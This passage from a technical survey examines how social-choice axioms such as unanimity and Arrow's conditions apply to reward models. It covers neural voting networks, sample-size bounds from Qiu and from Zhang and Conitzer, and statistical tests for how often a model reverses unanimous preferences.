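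so the network pays whenever it gives such an alternative a chance of winning. Another term compares the output with the alternative that beats all others by majority, if there is one. The anonymity term compares the outputs before and after shuffling the voters. The researchers also had to penalise profiles without a winner, since a network that elects nobody violates very little.

They tested each axiom on 400 new profiles to which it applied, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. The figures below are the percentages of profiles on which each axiom held when voters' rankings were random. Stable Voting is a recent rule based on the sizes of majorities. Independence is a version of Arrow's condition that the collective order of two alternatives should depend only on how voters rank those two.

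| Rule or network | Anonymity | Neutrality | Majority favourite wins | Unanimity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Convolutional network | 85.2 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Averaging network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 |
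| Averaging network, all renamings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |

For the last row, the researchers ran the averaging network on every renaming of the alternatives, up to 120 per profile, and averaged the results. This version comes close to Stable Voting but differs from every existing rule they compared it with on at least 9% of profiles.

The last network scored perfectly on anonymity and neutrality because of its design, since its loss included neither axiom. The perceptron and the convolutional network had anonymity in their losses but still violated it on 22% and 15% of profiles. So building a symmetry into the architecture worked much better than penalising its violation.

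The 100% for unanimity is weak evidence that the loss term helps, because the networks trained only on example winners had also satisfied the axiom on every test profile. The test is easy because it only forbids an alternative from winning if everyone prefers another. It doesn't check how the losers are ordered, whereas a reward model has to order every unanimous pair correctly. Ten voters with random rankings would all agree on a given pair in only one of 512 profiles on average, so most of the test profiles must have had just a few voters.

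All these tests drew new profiles from the same distribution as the training data, so the networks broke axioms even without distribution shift. An and Du, by contrast, describe the gap between accuracy and axiom satisfaction as appearing under such a shift.

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) puts the axioms into the training labels instead of the loss. It studies elections that choose a committee. For each sampled profile, a program searches all possible committees for the one that violates the fewest axioms, and a perceptron learns to predict that committee. The exhaustive search is feasible only when there are few alternatives, so this approach can't cover the space of answers that a language model can write.

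### Which of these losses a reward model could use

A voting network receives every voter's ranking each time it makes a decision. A reward model receives one prompt and one response, and the annotators' ballots affect it only through training. A voting network is therefore tested on new profiles, which are new ballots about the same five labels, whereas a reward model has to score new responses for which there are no ballots. Even if a voting network respects unanimity on every new profile, that is no evidence about how a reward model will score new responses.

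Some of the axiom losses have no use in reward modelling. The Bradley-Terry loss needs no anonymity term, because it is a sum over comparisons and doesn't depend on who made them. Developers can still use the unanimity term, which adds a penalty when all annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ but the score of $y$ doesn't exceed that of $y'$ by some margin. The penalty program of Nasipuri and colleagues contains the same term for linear rewards, and a developer could also add it to the loss of a larger network.

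Such a penalty needs several judgments on each pair, which most preference datasets lack, and it acts directly only on pairs that people have judged. It would also change scores on other prompts through the shared parameters, perhaps for the better if the network treats those prompts as similar. None of these experiments measured that effect.

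## Guarantees for prompts that nobody judged

Nobody has judged most of the prompts that users type. But if the judged prompts are a random sample of those that users will send, a developer can bound how often the model goes wrong on the rest, just as pollsters can reliably estimate the views of millions of voters by interviewing a thousand chosen at random.

### Sampling questions as well as people

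*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies collective decisions with too many issues and too many people for anyone to collect every opinion. Examples include juries, legislatures, company boards and preference training. A distribution $D$ weights each issue by its importance. To build the dataset, the developer repeatedly draws an issue from $D$ and a random person from the population, and records that person's opinion on the issue. In preference training with two options per issue, an issue is a prompt with a pair of answers, and an opinion is a comparison of the two answers.

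A mechanism then chooses a position on every issue, including those never drawn. It must choose from a limited set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates, which for a language model are the combinations of answers that the network can represent. Let $U(C)$ be the agreement rate of candidate $C$, the probability that a random person prefers $C$'s answer to a random prompt. Qiu's majority vote mechanism picks the candidate that agrees with the largest number of recorded comparisons.

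The main theorem gives a sample size at which the recorded agreement rates are accurate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's agreement rate in the sample is within $\epsilon$ of $U(C)$ if the number of comparisons is at least

$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})\Big(\log \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified. The chosen candidate's agreement rate is then within $2\epsilon$ of the best in $\mathcal{C}$. Because the theorem covers every candidate, it also applies to a model that the developer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't maximise agreement directly.

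The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of prompts on which the class can produce every combination of answers. A model that must answer every prompt alike has a VC dimension of 1, since it can't give two prompts different answers. A linear reward with $d$ features has a VC dimension of at most $d$. If each prompt has its own scores, the class can produce any combination on any number of prompts, so the VC dimension is infinite and no sample is large enough.

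For a linear reward with 768 features, setting $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$ and $c=1$ gives a bound of about 3.9 million comparisons. A reward model with seven billion parameters might have a VC dimension of about seven billion, which gives a bound of about 80 trillion. Sharper versions of the bound drop some of the logarithms but still require trillions of comparisons. Real reward models predict new comparisons far better than chance after training on a hundred thousand, so the bound is too pessimistic for them. It has to hold for every possible population and distribution of prompts, including ones on which a large network would learn nothing.

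### High agreement and reversed unanimity

The candidate with the highest agreement rate can reverse unanimous preferences. In the earlier example, P makes up 90% of traffic and 60% of people prefer the direct answer, while Q makes up 10% and everyone prefers the cautious answer. A model that treats both prompts alike has an agreement rate of 0.54 if it is direct and 0.46 if it is cautious. Qiu's mechanism therefore picks the direct model, against the unanimous preference on Q, and more comparisons make this choice more certain.

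A short calculation shows how agreement rates and unanimity are related. Let $U^*$ be the agreement rate of an ideal model that sides with the majority at every prompt. A model loses agreement relative to this ideal wherever it sides with a minority, and it loses the most, a full point, where it reverses a unanimous preference. So

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{the model reverses a unanimous preference at }x]\;\le\;U^*-U(C).$$

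In the example, $U^*=0.9\times0.6+0.1\times1=0.64$. The direct model falls short by 0.10, equal to the share of traffic at Q. Qiu's theorem bounds the part of the shortfall that comes from having too few comparisons. The rest comes from the limits of the model class, which here account for the whole 0.10.

Qiu anticipates this problem when defining a probabilistic version of the unanimity axiom. No mechanism can satisfy opposite unanimous preferences on two issues if every candidate treats those issues alike. The axiom therefore compares only candidates that differ on a single issue. If $C$ follows a unanimous preference on that issue and $C'$ reverses it, the probability that the mechanism avoids $C'$ must approach 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent.) The axiom requires nothing at prompts P and Q, because no candidate differs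 from another at Q alone.

The axiom also gives little protection to prompts that nobody judged. Under the majority vote mechanism, $C$ beats $C'$ as soon as one person has judged the prompt on which they differ. Until then, the two candidates fit the data equally well, and the mechanism may pick either. If a prompt makes up one in a million draws, 100,000 comparisons have about a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes about three million to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. In the long run the axiom protects every prompt with positive weight, but only because somebody eventually judges it.

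### Arrow's theorem with sampled ballots

With three or more answers per prompt, sampling runs into a version of Arrow's theorem. Qiu considers three conditions, each of which must hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows:

- The mechanism respects unanimity in the sense just described.
- The order of two answers depends only on how people order those two.
- If the population isn't evenly split on two answers, the mechanism settles on one order for them.

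When the class of candidates is unrestricted, no mechanism satisfies all three axioms for every population. To prove this, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a single ranking. No pair of answers can then tie, so by the third axiom the outcome becomes fixed as the sample grows. The mechanism then behaves like an ordinary voting rule with one voter per bloc, and by Arrow's theorem one bloc must be a dictator. But the mechanism treats equal blocs identically, so none of them can be a dictator. Collecting more comparisons therefore doesn't remove the conflict between the axioms.

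A second theorem covers restricted classes, such as networks with shared parameters. Qiu calls an ordering of some answers to a prompt privileged if any candidate that orders them differently could switch to it, changing nothing else, and still belong to the class. In Qiu's example, a jury ranks sentences for two defendants, one accused of a $5,000 burglary and the other of a $50,000 burglary, and considers it unfair to punish the first more harshly. Ranking community service above prison for the first defendant is privileged because switching to that ordering never breaks this rule, though switching away from it may. The jury can rank the sentences however it likes for a third defendant, who is on trial for an unrelated fraud.

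The impossibility holds whenever the privileged orderings at some issue form a cycle through at least three answers. This happens in the fraud case, where every ordering is privileged, and at every prompt when answers have separate scores. Shared parameters can remove the cycle by making some changes impossible without side effects. This has limited value because Qiu's conditions for restricted classes apply only where changes can be made without side effects, so a tightly coupled model satisfies them partly because fewer conditions apply to it. Qiu proves that some classes without such cycles allow a suitable mechanism, but leaves open whether all of them do.

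### Learning one policy from many people's judgments

In Qiu's model, each comparison comes from a newly drawn person. Real datasets take many comparisons from each annotator, so the number of people and the number of comparisons can differ enormously. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) treats these two numbers separately. Its examples are moral decisions by machines, such as which patient should receive a kidney. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework in learning theory for guaranteeing a small error with high probability.

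They define the problem as follows. There is a correct policy $c^*$ in a class $\mathcal{C}$, where a policy gives each case a yes-or-no label. Each of $m$ people has a personal policy, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on $c^*$. Each person then labels $\ell$ randomly drawn cases according to that personal policy. From these labels, the algorithm must find a policy $h$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

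$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[c^*(x)\neq h(x)]\le\epsilon.$$

Even a tiny dataset can be aggregated in different ways. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each label three cases described by three yes-or-no features, and a policy outputs yes when certain features are present. The policy that contradicts the fewest labels outputs yes whenever the first feature is present, even for a case that Alice accepted but Bob and Charlie rejected. If the developer first takes the majority label for each case, four policies tie for the best fit.

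The main theorem concerns the policy that contradicts the fewest labels. Suppose that a random person's label agrees with $c^*$ more often than with any other policy in the class, by a margin of at least $\alpha$. With the constants from the proof, this method finds $c^*$ exactly, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\ell m\ge\frac{18}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\ge\frac{72\beta^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}.$$

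The first condition limits the error from sampling cases, and the second limits the error from sampling people. The parameter $\beta$ measures how widely people's policies vary and is never more than $\tfrac12$. At $\beta=\tfrac12$ the two conditions coincide, so each person needs to label only one case.

For example, for a class of 1,000 policies, a margin of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $1800\times\ln 80{,}000\approx20{,}300$ people with one label each. A class of a million policies would need only about 32,800, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the class size. Halving the margin for the class of 1,000 quadruples the requirement to about 81,300. The formula's constants are larger than necessary. If each person gives only one label, the labels are independent, and a direct argument reduces the 20,300 to about 2,100.

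The condition on people is harder for existing datasets to meet. HH has 169,352 comparisons, more than enough for the first condition in this example, but they come from only 115 people. At $\beta=\tfrac12$, that is too few people for any margin, however many comparisons each person makes. It would be enough if each person's policy differed from the correct one on at most about 3.7% of cases, but that is hard to believe given how often annotators disagree.

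Zhang and Conitzer say the correct policy may be just "a useful fiction". The proof needs only a policy whose agreement rate is highest by the margin $\alpha$. That policy doesn't have to be correct, and people's own policies don't have to belong to the class. So the theorem also applies to prompts P and Q, where the two available models have agreement rates of 0.54 and 0.46, a margin of 0.08. With about 14,300 people giving one label each, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the developer will choose the direct model and therefore reverse the unanimous preference at Q.

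### Predicting each person's vote

Zhang and Conitzer also analyse a method that first estimates each person's policy from that person's labels, then holds a vote among the estimated policies on every case. Unlike pooled training, this method gives the voting rule a predicted ballot from every person, even on prompts that nobody judged. If the estimates are exact, the vote respects every preference that these people all share, including on prompts that none of them saw.

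The guarantee for voting requires many more labels than the one for the pooled method. For policies that consist of $n$ yes-or-no judgments about separate attributes, the general theorem for voting requires on the order of $n^{3.5}$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the theorem for the pooled method requires about $n^2$. An algorithm tailored to this setting needs only about $n$. The theory also assumes that people never contradict their own policies, but real annotators sometimes do.

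The vote can still be correct when the estimates contain small errors. If everyone prefers one answer and each estimated policy is independently wrong with probability 20%, a vote among a hundred of them will almost never choose a different answer. But estimates built on the same pretrained network may share its errors. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, two base models gave different rankings after identical training, which suggests that such shared errors are realistic. The developer must also either run all the individual models for each new answer or train a single network to imitate the vote, which brings back the shared parameters.

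### From "never" to "rarely"

A developer who already has a trained model can test it on new prompts, and the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the model class. Such a test checks whether an axiom holds with high probability, so the claim "the model never reverses a unanimous preference" becomes "the model rarely reverses one on prompts drawn the same way as the sample".

Suppose the developer draws 3,000 new prompts independently from $D$, each with a pair of answers, and knows whether people are unanimous on each pair. If the true violation rate were $v$, the developer would find no reversals with probability $(1-v)^{3000}$. That probability falls below 5% once $v$ exceeds about 0.1%, so a developer who finds no reversals can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. With one reversal, the limit rises to about 0.16%. If people are unanimous on only 600 of the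 3,000 pairs and there are no reversals, the limit is still 0.1% of all prompts, but it is about 0.5% of the prompts with unanimous preferences.

The test requires the developer to settle on a final model before drawing the prompts. A developer who tests 20 models on the same prompts and releases one with no reversals can claim only that its reversal rate is below about 0.2%, since one of the 20 may have passed by luck. Related prompts also weaken the result. If the 3,000 prompts come from 300 conversations of ten nearly identical questions each, they provide little more evidence than 300 prompts would, and the limit is closer to 1%.

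The unrealistic assumption is that a developer knows whether people are unanimous. One comparison can't establish this, and even a run of agreeing votes is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the population prefers an answer, a developer needs 299 votes for it and none against. Doing this for 3,000 pairs would take about 900,000 judgments.

A more conservative test needs fewer judgments. The developer asks $k$ randomly chosen people about each pair and counts the pairs on which all $k$ reject the model's choice. This count includes every true reversal, because if the whole population rejects the model's choice, so does any sample of it. A count of zero in 3,000 therefore limits the violation rate to 0.1% without requiring the developer to establish unanimity. However, a good model may fail this test. Suppose a model never reverses a unanimous preference but sides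 with a 20% minority on one prompt in 20. With four people per pair, the test would flag about 61 of the 3,000 prompts on average, and with ten people about 16.

Community Alignment, the dataset with at least ten annotators on 2,582 of its prompts, would allow a limited version of this test. Each annotator picked the best of four answers, so a developer could count how many of those prompts had an answer that every annotator picked but the model scored below another. A count of zero would put the rate of such failures at no more than about 0.12% of prompts, provided that the prompts and annotators were random samples and the model hadn't trained on them. Published experiments on reward models don't seem to include this count.

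Research on voting rules is somewhat more advanced. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* proposes the violation rate as a general measure for comparing rules and leaves PAC-style conclusions about it to future work. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) bounds the number of examples needed to learn a voting rule or an axiom when voters elect a committee. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) likewise treats a profile as a distribution from which voters are drawn. In the last two papers, the uncertainty is about the voters, while a reward model also has to score new alternatives.

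An and Du discuss certification, which means trying to prove that a trained network satisfies a property throughout a region of inputs. In restricted settings, researchers have certified that bidders can't gain by misreporting their values to an auction network. A certificate wouldn't depend on how often each input occurs. According to An and Du, though, the method scales poorly and its guarantees may not extend beyond the region checked. For text, it would also be hard to specify a region that contains every prompt on a subject and nothing else.

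### Which prompts the failures fall on

A violation rate of 0.1% means up to 1,000 reversals per million prompts, and they may all concern the same subject. Suppose questions about drug interactions make up 0.05% of traffic, and the model reverses every unanimous preference on them. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 22% chance of containing no such question, in which case the model passes the test. Developers can address this by sampling the subject separately, but only if they think of it in advance. About 300 random questions on drug interactions without a reversal would limit the violation rate on that subject to 1%, whereas collecting 300 through general sampling would take about 600,000 prompts. Similarly, if no annotator comes from a small community, a preference can look unanimous even though everyone in that community disagrees.

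The limit on the violation rate also changes when the mix of prompts does. If no kind of prompt becomes more than $w$ times as common as in the test, the violation rate grows by at most a factor of $w$. Suppose a pharmacy builds the model into its app, and questions about drug interactions rise from 0.05% to 2% of traffic. Then $w=40$, so a limit of 0.1% becomes 4%. The actual violation rate in the example rises from 0.05% to 2%, although neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed. For a kind of prompt that never appeared in the test distribution, such as questions about a new drug, $w$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

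Training prompts are rarely a random sample of traffic. Dai and Fleisig warn that representation may not be guaranteed when developers handpick the prompts. For example, a guarantee based on HH's harmlessness collection would mainly cover prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke the model. After release, some users also search for prompts on which the model fails. They can share the ones they find, so a failure that was one in a million under $D$ can become common.

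Policy training also changes which answers the model writes, which matters because the theorems treat a prompt and its pair of answers as one issue. A developer who tests a reward model on the original model's answers has therefore sampled from the wrong distribution, even if the prompts are right. Testing on the trained policy's answers corrects this until the next round of training. Hollender and Kraiczy prove unanimity over all directions for uniform comparison data. That guarantee wouldn't depend on the mix of prompts or answers, but it requires people's preferences to be linear in the embedding.
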